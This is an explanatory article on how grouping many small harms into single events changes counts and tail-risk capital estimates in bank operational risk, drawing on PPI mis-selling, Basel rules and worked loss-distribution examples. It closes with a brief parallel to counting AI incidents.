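# Grouping small harms into single events: the effect on estimated tail risk and on counts of AI incidents

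## Why a count of harms needs a definition of one event

Grouping means recording several harms as a single event because they share a cause. Banks do this with their losses, and people who keep databases of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether to do the same. The choice changes most of the statistics computed from the record, though not the harm itself.

Suppose a bank sells an unsuitable insurance policy to 10,000 customers and later has to compensate all of them. The payments range from £40 to £6,000 and total £20 million. One clerk records them as 10,000 separate losses, while another records a single loss of £20 million under the name of the product.

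| | One entry per payment | One entry for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 10,000 | 1 |
| Average size | £2,000 | £20 million |
| Largest event | £6,000 | £20 million |
| Total | £20 million | £20 million |

Both clerks kept accurate records. The long record shows what a typical customer lost, and the short one shows how much a single bad decision can cost. Errors arise when a reader compares a number from one record with a number from the other, or when a statistician uses either to predict the worst future year without checking what the clerk counted as one entry.

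The smallest unit in such a record is the individual harm, which in the example is one payment to one customer. The originating event is the single cause to which a clerk traces several harms, and a grouping rule is the stated basis for deciding which harms belong to one event. The originating event in the example might be the decision to sell the policy, the sales script, or the bonus scheme that rewarded staff for using the script. If each region wrote its own script, each script could count as a separate event. A £3 million fine for the same sales could easily be added to the single entry, but it would not clearly belong to any of the 10,000 separate entries.

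### What banks measure, and why they hold capital

Losses of this kind fall under operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. This definition comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for bank regulators. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* covers fraud, hacking, natural disasters, discrimination claims, data-entry errors, fines and legal settlements, but not damage to a bank's reputation.

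Conduct risk is the part of operational risk that comes from how a firm treats its customers and markets. Mitic (2017), in *Conduct Risk*, describes the typical pattern of losses from inside a bank, Santander UK. The firm pays thousands of customers between tens of pounds and a few thousand pounds each. It also pays legal fees and fines, which can each run to millions. The customer payments are more frequent than other operational losses and smaller on average.

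Modellers split the problem into frequency, the number of events in a year, and severity, the size of each event. Average frequency times average severity gives the loss to expect in an ordinary year. The two clerks agree on this figure, since 10,000 events of £2,000 and one event of £20 million both total £20 million, but they disagree about bad years.

How bad a year can get depends on the tail of the loss distribution, where losses are rare and very large. In a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of a very large loss falls slowly as the size grows, roughly as a power of the size. For example, each doubling of the size might cut the chance to a quarter. Under a bell curve, each further doubling cuts the chance by a much larger factor than the last. Operational losses often look fat-tailed. Mitic remarks that the largest 5% of them can make up 95% of the total, in which case most recorded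 losses add little to it.

The tail matters because a bank has to survive it. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the reasoning for bad loans, which also applies to operational losses. A bank treats the losses it expects as a cost of doing business and covers them through its prices and through provisions, which are sums it charges against profit in advance. When losses occasionally far exceed that level, capital, which is largely the owners' stake in the bank, absorbs the excess so that creditors do not have to. Holding enough capital for the worst imaginable year would be wasteful, because the bank could put the resources to better use, but holding too little makes insolvency likely. Supervisors therefore choose a small probability of failure that they can accept and calculate how much capital a bank needs to stay within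 it.

That amount is based on the 99.9% value-at-risk, the level that losses over the next year have a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding. The Basel Committee conceded that this standard might seem rather high, but justified it partly by saying that banks' own estimates would contain errors. For years, the largest banks could use their own models to calculate the figure for operational risk. The Committee's current standard, in force since January 2023, no longer allows this.

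No bank has a thousand years of records, and the sets of conduct losses that Mitic shows cover only five years. A modeller therefore has to fit a curve to the recorded losses and extrapolate it to estimate the losses in a one-in-a-thousand year. The shape of the curve depends on the sizes of the entries, which depend on the rule for grouping losses. Banking rules require firms to enter losses with a common cause as one loss, and in an example from Mitic, doing so raised the capital estimate about fourteen-fold.

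### Payment protection insurance

The losses behind that example came largely from payment protection insurance (PPI), which led to the costliest mis-selling scandal in British retail banking. A PPI policy covered the repayments on a loan, credit card or mortgage if the borrower fell ill, had an accident or lost their job. British lenders sold as many as 64 million policies, most of them between 1990 and 2010, according to *Payment protection insurance explained* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms in the UK behave.

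The product had a legitimate use, and not every sale was bad. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, describes several kinds of bad sale in *What is PPI*. Some sellers added the policy without the customer's agreement, told customers they would not get the loan without it, or sold a policy that did not suit the buyer's circumstances. Until a ban in 2009, lenders on certain loans also added the whole premium to the debt on the first day and charged interest on it.

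Refinancing made this worse. *Banking industry hopes to draw a line under the PPI saga* (Watson, 2020) quotes Dominic Lindley of the think tank New City Agenda on borrowers who replaced one loan with another. Each time, they got a tiny refund on the old insurance policy and took on a new one. After a few rounds, insurance costs made up a good part of their debt.

A second ground for complaint emerged in November 2014, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Plevin* on a lender that had not disclosed its commission on a policy. The FCA's closing report, *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline* (2020), puts average compensation near the end of the scheme at around £2,000 for a mis-sold policy and around £740 for an unfair commission. A strict reader of the common-cause rule could argue that PPI, usually described as one scandal, was two events, because a misleading sales pitch and a hidden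 commission are different causes.

Anyone who records a case like PPI compensation as one event has to keep revising its size for years, because the bill grew for most of a decade. Lloyds, the bank that ended up paying most, broke with its rivals in 2011 and set aside £3.2 billion, a massive sum at the time, according to The Irish Times' *Tsunami of last-minute PPI claims sees compensation bill spiral to £50bn*. By October 2016 its provision had reached £17.1 billion, according to The Guardian's *UK banks have set aside more than £40bn for PPI compensation* (2016). BloombergQuint's *U.K. Banks Pay $66 Billion as Costliest Ever Scandal Winds Down* gives a final figure for Lloyds of £21.8 billion, nearly seven times the first estimate.

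Published totals for the whole industry disagree, mostly because some measure money paid and others measure money set aside. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling regulation and redress* counted £22.2 billion paid to more than 12 million customers between April 2011 and November 2015. The Guardian's total for October 2016 was £40.2 billion in provisions. Mitic's figure of £40.3 billion comes from the same Guardian graphic, with a late addition from Barclays. He labels it as payouts, but customers had received only about £26 billion by the end of 2016, according to the regulator's yearly figures.

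The FCA's *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* gives a final running total of £38.3 billion, paid between January 2011 and December 2019. The FCA stopped updating that series during the pandemic, while firms were still working through a rush of complaints that arrived just before the August 2019 deadline. Its half-yearly complaints statistics cover the remaining payments. *Aggregate complaints data* records £1.99 billion of PPI compensation for the first half of 2020, and later FCA releases record £1.22 billion for the second half, £274 million for the first half of 2021 and £69 million for the second half of 2021.

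These add up to roughly £42 billion by the end of 2021. The true sum is probably a little higher, since the monthly series covers only 23 firms, which received 95% of the complaints. The two series overlap in the second half of 2019, when the half-yearly figure is about 5% larger. New City Agenda's total of more than £53.5 billion, which Watson reports, is higher still because it covers money set aside and includes the banks' administrative costs.

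The number of events here depends on what counts as one event. The FCA counted 32.4 million complaints, or about £1,200 of compensation per complaint. But complaints are an imperfect measure of harms. In the final period of the scheme, about a quarter of the complaints that firms decided came from people for whom they could find no policy. If all the harm from one firm counts as one event, the same compensation is spread over 23 events averaging about £1.7 billion each.

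The banks' accounts divide the scandal in yet another way. *Paper of the year* (2020), an article in the trade publication Risk.net about Mitic's later work, describes banks making provisions of hundreds of millions of pounds a quarter at the height of the scandal. The accounts therefore show one scandal as a series of very large entries that match neither customers nor causes. The figure of 64 million policies measures exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred.

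Counting each scandal as one event gives a short list in which one case, the mis-selling of payment protection insurance (PPI), is far larger than the rest. BloombergQuint puts the next most expensive case in UK retail banking, the mis-selling of products meant to protect borrowers against changes in interest rates, at about £4.9 billion, roughly a tenth of the cost of PPI. A forecaster working from that list has to rely almost entirely on PPI.

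### The same problem with AI

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system has some part in a harm. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and a faulty update makes it recommend twice the safe dose of a common painkiller. Over one weekend, 3,000 customers get the wrong answer, 200 of them follow it and 12 end up in hospital. This could count as one incident because there was one faulty update, or as 12 if each hospital admission counts, 200 if each customer who followed the advice counts, or 3,000 if even wrong answers that nobody acted on count. If the chain rents its chatbot from a supplier whose update also reached four other chains, someone has to decide whether that makes one incident or five.

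The structure is close to that of PPI. A single decision is repeated across many people, most of whom suffer little, and the total harm depends on how far the product had spread before anyone noticed. Compensation payments can be added up in pounds, but it is much less clear how to add a hospital stay to a wrongful arrest or a false accusation. A bank also groups its own losses, from its own accounts, and its supervisor can ask to see its grouping policy. AI harms occur across many companies, and outsiders often record them. These outsiders have no common grouping rule, because databases and laws define a single AI incident differently.

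Whether what banks learned about grouping applies to AI harms depends largely on how one interprets the fourteen-fold rise. Mitic considers the higher figure grossly inflated by fitting fat-tailed curves to a few huge entries. His argument has some merit, but he worked for a bank when he made it, and banks generally prefer lower capital requirements.

The other reading is that the payments did have a common cause and did arrive together, so a model that treated them as thousands of unrelated mishaps understated the risk. To the extent that this is right, a database that logs AI harms one at a time will understate the harm that a single flaw in a widely used system can do. But grouping those harms and fitting a curve to the result could, to the extent that Mitic is right, produce a forecast of catastrophe from very few data points. Both effects can contribute to the same capital figure, and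 the figure alone does not show how much of the rise is due to each.

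## The banking rule that losses with a common cause are one loss

A bank that builds its own model of operational risk has to decide which records make up one loss before it can fit a curve to its losses. Basel II, the 2006 version of the international banking standards, required banks to develop criteria for losses from related events but gave no further detail. Most banks grouped losses with similar causes, though they interpreted causation differently.

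The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a consultation draft that the Committee finalised in June 2011, was more specific. Under the draft, a bank should enter losses from a common event as a single loss in its calculation dataset (the records it uses to fit its model), unless it models the causal link or dependence between them in some other way. The Committee's examples include a natural disaster that damages several sites, and a data breach after which a bank refunds many fraud victims and pays to reissue their cards.

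A bank might log small losses with no causal link, such as a month of card fraud, as one line because recording each would cost more than it was worth. But it should generally keep such bundles out of its model, since entering them as single losses "distorts reality and lacks theoretical grounding". The Committee gives the example of a bank that records 1,000 minor thefts and breakages, worth €50,000 in total, as one line. Because the average is €50, the bank concludes that none reaches its €1,000 modelling threshold. In fact, 999 of them cost €49 each and one theft cost €1,049, so the bank should have included that theft in its model.

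The EU later wrote the grouping rule into law. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/959* (2018) required supervisors to confirm that a bank recorded all losses from one originating event (a "root event") as a single loss. The recorded amount had to include compensation, legal fees and penalties, so a fine for mis-selling belonged in the same entry as the refunds.

The Commission dropped the explicit exception for banks that model dependence in another way. A bank could still count losses with a common cause separately, but it had to document and justify any such exception "to prevent undue reduction" of its capital requirement. The grouping provisions contained no equivalent safeguard against a requirement that was too high.

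### Why linked losses belong together

The exception in the 2010 draft implies the Committee's main reason for grouping, which it did not state explicitly. The draft lets a bank skip grouping if it has modelled the dependence between losses, so grouping must be a way of representing that dependence. Otherwise, the usual models draw each loss independently.

Suppose a flaw in a bank's sales process comes to light in one year out of ten, and each time leads to 1,000 refunds of £1,000. The bank pays £1 million in those years and nothing in the others, an average of 100 refunds a year. If the refunds were unrelated, the yearly number would stay close to 100, and even the worst year in a thousand would bring only about 130 refunds, or £130,000. A bank that held that much capital would be about £870,000 short each time the flaw came to light.

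Grouping also keeps a bank from missing small losses that each fall below its collection threshold, the size at which it starts to record a loss. The Committee describes a bank with a €10,000 threshold whose three branches each suffer €8,000 of damage in the same natural disaster. No branch reports its loss, so the model omits the full €24,000, which the Committee called unacceptable. The bank should compare the threshold with the group's total, so it has to collect the small losses first.

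Mis-selling is an extreme case of many small losses with a common cause. *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011) sets out the rules for banks that pool their loss records through ORX, an industry association. Members report events of €20,000 or more, the same minimum as in the Basel Committee's current standard. Refunds for mis-sold payment protection insurance (PPI) were about £2,000 each. If every refund counted as its own event, almost all of them would fall below the threshold, and the remaining entries would mostly be fines and legal bills.

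The €20,000 threshold complicates any comparison between grouped and ungrouped records. If a bank applied it to each payment, it would record none of a £20 million scandal made up of 10,000 payments of about £2,000 each. Mitic could model individual customer payments only because the data included losses well below €20,000.

### How far back the cause goes

To group losses by cause, a bank has to identify the originating event, which Laycock defines as "the initial event without which none of the related losses would have occurred". Somebody first has to decide which losses are related before applying this definition, and a wider group usually has an earlier cause.

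Mitic makes a similar point with a product that a bank introduces region by region over several years. The originating event could be the decision to sell the product or each regional launch, and the bank could divide the losses further by branch, sales force or type of customer. He also reports a rival view that the originating event is the contract with each customer, because without a contract there would be no breach and nothing to compensate.

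Suppose the product goes on sale over 4 years in 5 regions with 40 branches each, and leads to 100,000 refunds worth £200 million. The possible records then look like this:

| What counts as the originating event | Number of events | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to sell | 1 | £200 million |
| The launch in each region | 5 | £40 million |
| Sales in each region in each year | 20 | £10 million |
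| Sales at each branch | 200 | £1 million |
| Sales at each branch in each year | 800 | £250,000 |
| The contract with each customer | 100,000 | £2,000 |

A risk manager could argue for any of these. The contract seems the weakest explanation of what went wrong, because customers whom the bank treated fairly had contracts too. It better explains legal liability, since each customer has a separate claim against the bank.

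In practice, banks choose options near the top of the table. According to Mitic, they usually define very few originating events, so hundreds of thousands of payments become ten, twenty or thirty losses. Some banks group by accounting period instead. Grouping by period fits poorly with a rule about causes, because it can merge two unrelated scandals from the same year and split one long scandal into several losses.

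Mitic saw no specific regulatory directive on how to group conduct losses. ORX already had a rule for its own database, though its members could use other definitions internally. Laycock explains that refunds to many clients are one event if they stem from the same allegation, whether the clients sue together or settle one by one. Frauds against many victims are also one event if they follow a common plan, but repeated mistakes by one employee are separate events.

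Concrete rules probably do more for consistency than the general definition does. For example, one of the Basel Committee's sample policies treats all damage from a typhoon within 72 hours as a single loss. The limit is arbitrary, but two clerks who apply it should get the same answer.

Even when everyone agrees that a set of losses is one event, it can appear in a database more than once. Laycock gives the example of a disease outbreak in Hong Kong that causes losses in three business lines and at the corporate centre. The bank treats this as one event but sends ORX four linked records, one for each part of the business. Anyone who counts the records without following the links will count four events instead of one.

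### The Lloyds TSB pensions case

English courts faced a version of this problem in *Lloyds TSB General Insurance Holdings and others v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance*, which reached the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, in 2003. CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* explains that the banks had sold people private pension plans in place of their occupational schemes. The banks had to compensate customers who had received bad advice, and they wanted their insurers to pay.

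Lloyds TSB faced around 22,000 claims, according to Post Online's *Mis-selling claim hit by aggregation failure*. Devereux Chambers' *Aggregation of insurance claims* puts the total at about £100 million, and Mondaq's *Counting claims after Lloyds TSB* puts it at about £125 million. Either way, the average claim was roughly £5,000. The bank's insurance policy had a deductible of £1 million, so the bank had to bear the first £1 million of each claim itself. The insurer therefore owed nothing if the losses counted as 22,000 claims, but nearly the whole total if they counted as one.

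Mondaq's *Aggregation of pension mis-selling claims* reproduces the policy's clause for combining claims, which counted a series of claims as one if they resulted from "any single act or omission (or a related series of acts or omissions)". The bank argued that all the claims resulted from a systemic failure by management to train its sales representatives properly. The courts assumed that this was true and decided only whether such a failure could make thousands of claims count as one under the policy's wording.

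The trial judge thought it could. Mondaq's *Aggregation of losses* reports that he found the failure to train staff was the real cause of the claims, and that bad advice was its virtually inevitable result. The Court of Appeal unanimously reached the same outcome, though not by his main reasoning.

The House of Lords reversed the decision on 31 July 2003. According to Mondaq's account of the ruling, the bank was liable to each customer because a representative had failed to give that customer the best advice, and this was a different failure each time. The lack of training broke the regulator's rules but was irrelevant to the bank's civil liability to customers. The claims therefore did not come from a single act or omission or from a related series of them, and the insurer did not have to pay.

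The Lords' ruling is close to the view that each customer contract is a separate originating event. Applying it to capital models would be a mistake, because the Lords were deciding which act made the bank liable under one insurance clause, while a modeller wants to know whether the losses are likely to arrive together. The trial judge's finding matters more to the modeller, because if poor training makes bad advice virtually inevitable, thousands of claims depend on one management failure. Under the ORX rule, the 22,000 claims would probably be one event, since they share an underlying allegation.

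A bank's incentive to group losses also depends on why it is counting them. Lloyds TSB wanted a single event because it was claiming on its insurance. A bank calculating its capital may prefer thousands of small events, because grouping can raise the requirement. Even within insurance, according to Mondaq, combining claims can help either the customer, when there is a deductible on each claim, or the insurer, when there is a cap on what it pays for each claim.

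Drafters of insurance policies can define the link between claims as broadly or narrowly as they like. The minimum terms for solicitors' insurance in England, quoted in a 2017 UK Supreme Court judgment, list several separate grounds for treating claims as one. The bank capital rules had no comparable list and left each bank to write its own policy on when to group losses.

### The formula that replaced the models

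The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed withdrawing banks' own models of operational risk because the models were complex and modelling practices varied so widely that the results were hard to compare. Differences in how banks grouped losses can only have made comparison harder.

Grouping would still have mattered under the first version of the replacement, because its formula treated losses differently above size thresholds. ORX (2016) calculated that one extra euro of loss could change the loss part of the formula by up to 10%. A bank could have crossed a threshold just by merging two entries. ORX also asked the Committee for guidance on how to combine losses into single events.

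The final version, set out in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, has no such steps and starts from the business indicator, a measure of the bank's size based on its financial statements. The bank multiplies the first €1 billion of this indicator by 12%, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15%, and anything above that by 18%. The sum is the business indicator component (BIC).

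The bank then adjusts the BIC for its own history. The loss component (LC) is 15 times its average yearly operational losses over the previous ten years, and the two figures together give the internal loss multiplier (ILM):

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

Capital = BIC × ILM

If the loss component equals the BIC, the multiplier is 1. Higher losses raise it above 1, but the exponent and logarithm dampen the increase.

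The calculation uses the total of the losses, so one loss of €500 million has the same effect on the average as 5,000 losses of €100,000. The bank does not fit a curve to the individual losses. Grouping still affects which losses enter the total, because a loss event counts only if it reaches €20,000. National supervisors can raise that minimum to €100,000 for larger banks.

Suppose a bank has a business indicator of €10 billion, and so a BIC of €1.47 billion. Its ordinary losses average €50 million a year, and over the past decade it has also paid €500 million in mis-selling refunds of €2,000 each. If it treats each refund as a separate event, all of them fall below the threshold, and its capital requirement is about €1.23 billion. If it groups them, its average losses double to €100 million a year and the requirement rises by about a fifth, to about €1.48 billion. This is much smaller than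 the fourteen-fold rise in Mitic's example.

Grouping can also help a bank remove an old scandal from its loss record. Supervisors may let a bank exclude losses that are no longer relevant, such as settled legal cases with no similar exposure elsewhere in the business. The Committee suggests a minimum loss size for such requests, for example 5% of the bank's average losses. The refunds from a mis-selling scandal could meet that minimum if they are grouped as one loss, even though each refund would be too small on its own.

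The formula also changes how a bank dates the losses from a long scandal. In the models, a grouped loss needed one date. Laycock told ORX members to use the first date, while the Basel Committee thought the last date was more prudent for banks that discard old data, because a loss with an early date could drop out of the data too soon. Under the standardised approach, a bank instead assigns the losses from a common event to the years in which it books them.

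Many, but not all, ORX members had asked for this. It smooths the calculation, because losses from a scandal booked over five years leave the ten-year window gradually instead of all at once. ORX acknowledged the drawback that a loss can keep affecting capital long after the risk behind it materialised.

The Basel Committee calls for ten years of data and a policy on grouped losses, but it gives no test for deciding which losses share an event. It also lets national supervisors set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, in which case past losses do not affect the minimum requirement.

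The EU has taken this option. Since January 2025, its minimum requirement for operational risk has been the business indicator component alone, so the way a European bank groups its losses doesn't change the capital the formula requires. Larger banks still have to keep loss records. Draft technical standards on regalert.today cover when calculating the annual loss would be "unduly burdensome" and how to adjust the loss data after a merger.

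The UK has also chosen a multiplier of 1, but its new rules are not due to start until January 2027, and the older approaches remain in force until then. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, can also require extra capital from an individual bank. It assesses conduct risk separately from other operational risks and relies heavily on judgement, so a past mis-selling scandal can still raise a British bank's total capital requirement.

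## How grouping changes the capital estimate

*Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (2016) reports that virtually every bank with its own operational risk model used the loss distribution approach. In this approach, the modeller fits one distribution to the frequency of losses and another to their severity, then combines them to estimate how large the yearly total could be. Grouping losses changes both distributions because it produces fewer, larger losses.

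### The calculation step by step

Actuaries had used the method on insurance claims for decades before Frachot, Georges and Roncalli (2001), in *Loss Distribution Approach for operational risk*, set it out for banks. Mitic follows their version:

1. Count the recorded losses and divide by the number of years they cover. This gives the average yearly frequency, λ (lambda).
2. Fit a curve to the sizes of the recorded losses.
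3. Simulate one year. Draw a random number of losses from a Poisson distribution with average λ, draw that many sizes from the fitted curve, and add them up.
4. Repeat step 3 many times.
5. Sort the simulated yearly totals and find the 99.9th percentile, which only one total in a thousand exceeds.

The Poisson distribution in step 3 models the number of events in a year, assuming they happen independently and at a steady average rate. Its standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically differs from its average, is the square root of that average. If a bank averages 6 losses a year, the count typically varies by about 2.4, or 40%. At an average of 38,000 losses a year, it varies by about 195, or 0.5%.

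There is usually no exact formula for the yearly total, so modellers simulate it. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, recommends at least 100,000 simulated years to estimate the 99.9% point. With 100,000 years, the estimate is roughly the hundredth-largest total. Mitic finds that the estimate sometimes stabilises only after more than a million simulated years, which can take an hour or two to run.

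Running more simulations reduces only the error from random draws. Every simulated year comes from the same two distributions, which may be based on very little data. Basel II required only five years of a bank's own losses, or three when the bank first adopted such a model (Shevchenko, 2009, *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*).

The standard model also assumes that the size of one loss does not depend on the size of another, that the number of losses does not depend on their sizes, and that all the sizes come from the same distribution. Frachot, Roncalli and Salomon (2004), who list these assumptions in *The Correlation Problem in Operational Risk*, consider the ones about size quite reasonable if the bank collects its data reliably and models similar losses together.

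For refunds to customers, independent sizes are plausible, since customers' loan balances are largely unrelated. The Poisson draw is harder to defend because it treats each refund as a separate accident, so 10,000 refunds in January would not make a refund in February any more likely.

### 190,000 payments and 30 losses

The fourteen-fold rise comes from an example in which Mitic modelled about 190,000 conduct risk payments, which also existed in grouped form as 30 losses. The capital estimate was about £260 million from the individual payments and nearly £3,700 million from the 30 grouped losses.

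He does not report how much the bank paid in total, how many years the payments covered, how large each group was or which curves he fitted, so nobody can reproduce the two figures from the paper. His disclaimer says that the values in the paper are "just illustrations" and do not represent losses at his employer, Santander, so it is unclear how closely the figures follow a real calculation. They show what can happen when a bank groups its losses, but not how large the effect usually is.

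The capital estimate is hard to interpret without knowing what period the data covered. If the payments were independent and varied only moderately in size, the estimate would be close to the average yearly total. An average of £260 million a year would mean about £1,370 per payment if the data covered one year, but about £6,800 if they covered five. The second figure is above Mitic's usual range for customer payments. So either the data covered a short period, or the curve he fitted to the individual payments had a tail long enough to push the estimate well above an average year.

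### A simpler example without a fat tail

An invented example can separate the effect of grouping from the effect of the fitted curve. Suppose a bank makes 190,000 refunds over five years, an average of 38,000 a year. The mean refund is £1,000 and the standard deviation is also £1,000, so the bank pays £190 million in total, or an average of £38 million a year.

If the refunds are independent, large and small ones mostly average out and the number of refunds hardly changes from year to year, so the yearly total has a standard deviation of about £276,000. A sum of so many independent payments closely follows a bell curve, whose 99.9% point is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. The 99.9% value-at-risk is therefore about £39 million, barely more than the cost of an ordinary year.

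Now suppose the bank puts the same refunds into 30 equal groups of £6.33 million each. An average year has 6 groups, so the average yearly cost is still £38 million. But the number of groups can easily be 3 in one year and 10 in another, and each additional group adds more than 6,000 refunds.

Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, the chance of 15 or more groups in a year is about 0.14%, and the chance of 16 or more is about 0.05%. The 99.9% point is therefore 15 groups, which cost £95 million.

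Grouping has raised the estimate by a factor of about 2.4, entirely because refunds now arrive thousands at a time. The calculation has no fat tail. All the groups are the same size, so the model never simulates one larger than those on record.

The size of the rise also depends on whether a bank subtracts the expected loss from its capital figure. Frachot, Georges and Roncalli note that some institutions used the full 99.9% figure, while the Basel Committee had proposed subtracting the expected loss. Mitic's calculation uses the full figure. If the bank in the invented example subtracts its expected loss of £38 million, its capital rises from about £850,000 to £57 million, which is 67 times as much instead of 2.4 times.

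### How the rise depends on the size of the groups

Shevchenko gives the general formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the yearly total. When the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the average number of losses multiplied by the average squared loss. Squaring gives large losses much more weight, so replacing many small losses with a few large ones raises the variance even if the total stays the same.

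Suppose there are λ payments a year on average, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The bank puts them into groups of k payments, and the groups arrive independently. There are now λ/k groups a year. Each has an average size of kμ and an average squared size of k²μ² + kσ², provided the sizes of the payments inside it are independent. The yearly total then has:

Mean = (λ/k) × kμ = λμ

Variance = (λ/k) × (k²μ² + kσ²) = λ(kμ² + σ²)

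The group size k affects the variance but not the mean. Unless the payments vary enormously, σ² soon becomes negligible as k increases, and the variance grows roughly in proportion to k. The standard deviation therefore grows roughly with the square root of k, so quadrupling the group size about doubles it. In the invented example, grouping raises the standard deviation from £276,000 to about £15.5 million.

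The table applies this to other ways of dividing the same 190,000 refunds. The average yearly cost is £38 million in every row.

| Refunds per group | Groups in five years | Average groups a year | Groups in a one-in-a-thousand year | 99.9% value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no grouping) | 190,000 | 38,000 | about 38,850 average-sized refunds | £39 million |
| 100 | 1,900 | 380 | 442 | £44 million |
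| 1,000 | 190 | 38 | 58 | £58 million |
| 6,333 | 30 | 6 | 15 | £95 million |
| 38,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 | £190 million |
| 190,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | £570 million |

Grouping harms into small events changes the capital estimate little, because hundreds of events still average out over a year. The estimate rises quickly once the groups are so large that only a few arrive each year. If the whole scandal is treated as one event, the estimate is nearly 15 times the ungrouped figure, again without a fat tail.

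This ratio is close to Mitic's, but only by coincidence, since he had 30 groups rather than one. It also depends on three scandals, each costing £190 million, happening in the same year. A rate of one scandal in five years implies about a one-in-a-thousand chance of that, but the bank has had only one such scandal and has no evidence about how often three would happen together.

Real groups also differ in size. In one set of grouped losses that Mitic presents, 33 losses total €3,059 million, and the largest is €1,208 million, about two-fifths of the total. Suppose one of the 30 groups in the invented example also makes up two-fifths of the total, at £76 million, and the other 29 share the remaining £114 million equally. If the model draws only from these 30 sizes, the 99.9% value-at-risk is about £240 million instead of £95 million, although the average year still costs £38 million.

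Dividing the refunds into unequal groups therefore raises the estimate well above the one from 30 equal groups, even without fitting a fat-tailed curve that can produce losses larger than any on record. But much of the £240 million comes from simulated years in which the largest group occurs three times. That scenario makes sense if the largest group represents a kind of failure that could recur, but not if it represents a single scandal that is now over.

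### Whether the payments arrive together

The higher estimates are realistic only if the payments in each group arrive together. PPI complaints give some evidence on this. The FCA counted 3.7 million complaints in the first ten months of the two-year publicity campaign before the deadline and 8.9 million in the remaining 14, including 1.4 million in August 2019, the final month. If complaints had been independent and had arrived at a steady rate, a typical month would have differed from the campaign average of about 525,000 by only about 700.

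Not every complaint leads to a payment, and these figures cover the whole industry rather than one bank. But complaints made independently of each other could not have produced such a surge. People were responding to a campaign that encouraged them to complain and to an approaching deadline.

British car finance is a more recent case. Lenders had failed to tell borrowers about commission and other arrangements with car dealers, and the FCA (2026) confirmed an industry-wide compensation scheme. It expected firms to pay about £7.5 billion in total and an average of £829 per agreement, which is close to the £1,000 refund in the invented example.

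A single decision by a regulator or court can affect millions of customers at once. On updated data, the FCA's original proposals would have covered 16.8 million agreements, but its final rules covered 12.1 million, which removed 4.7 million possible payments. The Upper Tribunal suspended parts of the scheme in July 2026 after lenders and others challenged it, according to the FCA's *PS26/3* (2026).

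However, the payments in a group can be spread over several years. ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* (2026) points out that large losses can keep growing for years, while models typically assign each loss to a single period. Suppose the bank in the invented example pays for each of its 30 equal groups in five equal yearly instalments. The bank is then paying for about 30 groups in an average year, and the 99.9% value-at-risk falls from £95 million to about £61 million. The reduction disappears if the bank must recognise the full cost in its accounts as soon as the problem is discovered.

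The £95 million estimate could also be too low, because the model treats the 30 groups as independent. If they are regional or yearly portions of one PPI scandal, the same court ruling or deadline could trigger many of them together, and the lower rows of the table would be more accurate.

A bank can also represent the dependence by keeping the 190,000 refunds separate and drawing their yearly number from a negative binomial distribution, a common alternative to the Poisson that lets the count vary more. If the standard deviation of the count is about 15,500 refunds, as in the example with 30 equal groups, the 99.9% value-at-risk is about £104 million. This is close to the £95 million from grouping because refunds occur in clusters under both methods.

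A bank with five years of data has only five yearly counts from which to estimate that standard deviation, but five counts can be enough to reject the Poisson assumption. If refunds were independent, the yearly count would almost always be within about 600 of the average of 38,000. A bank that made 25,000 refunds one year and 50,000 the next could therefore rule out independence. Mitic does not give the yearly counts for his 190,000 payments, so readers cannot make this check.

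Frachot, Roncalli and Salomon argue that dependence between operational losses is usually weak. They find that the correlation between the yearly totals of two classes of loss is typically below 5%, so a bank that adds up the capital for each class will hold too much. But they compare different classes, such as internal fraud and damage to buildings, and assume that losses within a class have independent sizes. So their result does not show that refunds for the same product arrive independently.

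Their formula also puts a much higher limit on the correlation between two yearly totals for small customer payments than for fat-tailed losses. The limit is 50% if the payments in both classes have a standard deviation equal to their mean, as in the invented example, and it is reached when the two counts are perfectly correlated. Daniel Stahl, an internal auditor at the US bank BB&T, found that allowing for correlation between losses could raise operational risk capital by 16% to 55%, according to *Correlation of op risk losses could send capital soaring*.

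### What "inflated" means

Mitic calls the higher figure grossly inflated. In *The problems with conduct risk loss aggregation*, which he wrote as Santander's UK head of operational risk methodology, he warned that grouping could seriously distort capital calculations. Readers can't judge whether the figure is inflated without knowing what the correct one would be.

The £260 million estimate from the ungrouped payments is a poor benchmark and could easily be too low, because the model behind it ignores the payments' common causes. If grouping raised it by the same factor as 30 equal groups do in the invented example, the result would be about £640 million, still far below £3,700 million. Unequal groups could explain some of the gap, and fitting a fat-tailed curve to 30 points could explain much of the rest, but Mitic gives too little information to tell how much each contributes.

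Mitic also objects that grouped losses always produce a much higher capital estimate than "anticipated future losses" justify. But the 99.9% value-at-risk is supposed to cover a year far worse than the bank anticipates. When losses come in a few large waves, a correct model should produce an estimate far above anticipated losses.

Mitic has a better argument if one compares the capital with the payments themselves. Even if the 190,000 payments averaged a generous £5,000, they would total £950 million. A capital requirement of £3.7 billion would then be nearly four times what the bank had paid those customers, and it would have to cover only one year. But Lloyds set aside £3.2 billion for PPI in 2011, so a conduct loss on that scale is possible at a very large British bank. Mitic does not say how large the bank in his example is.

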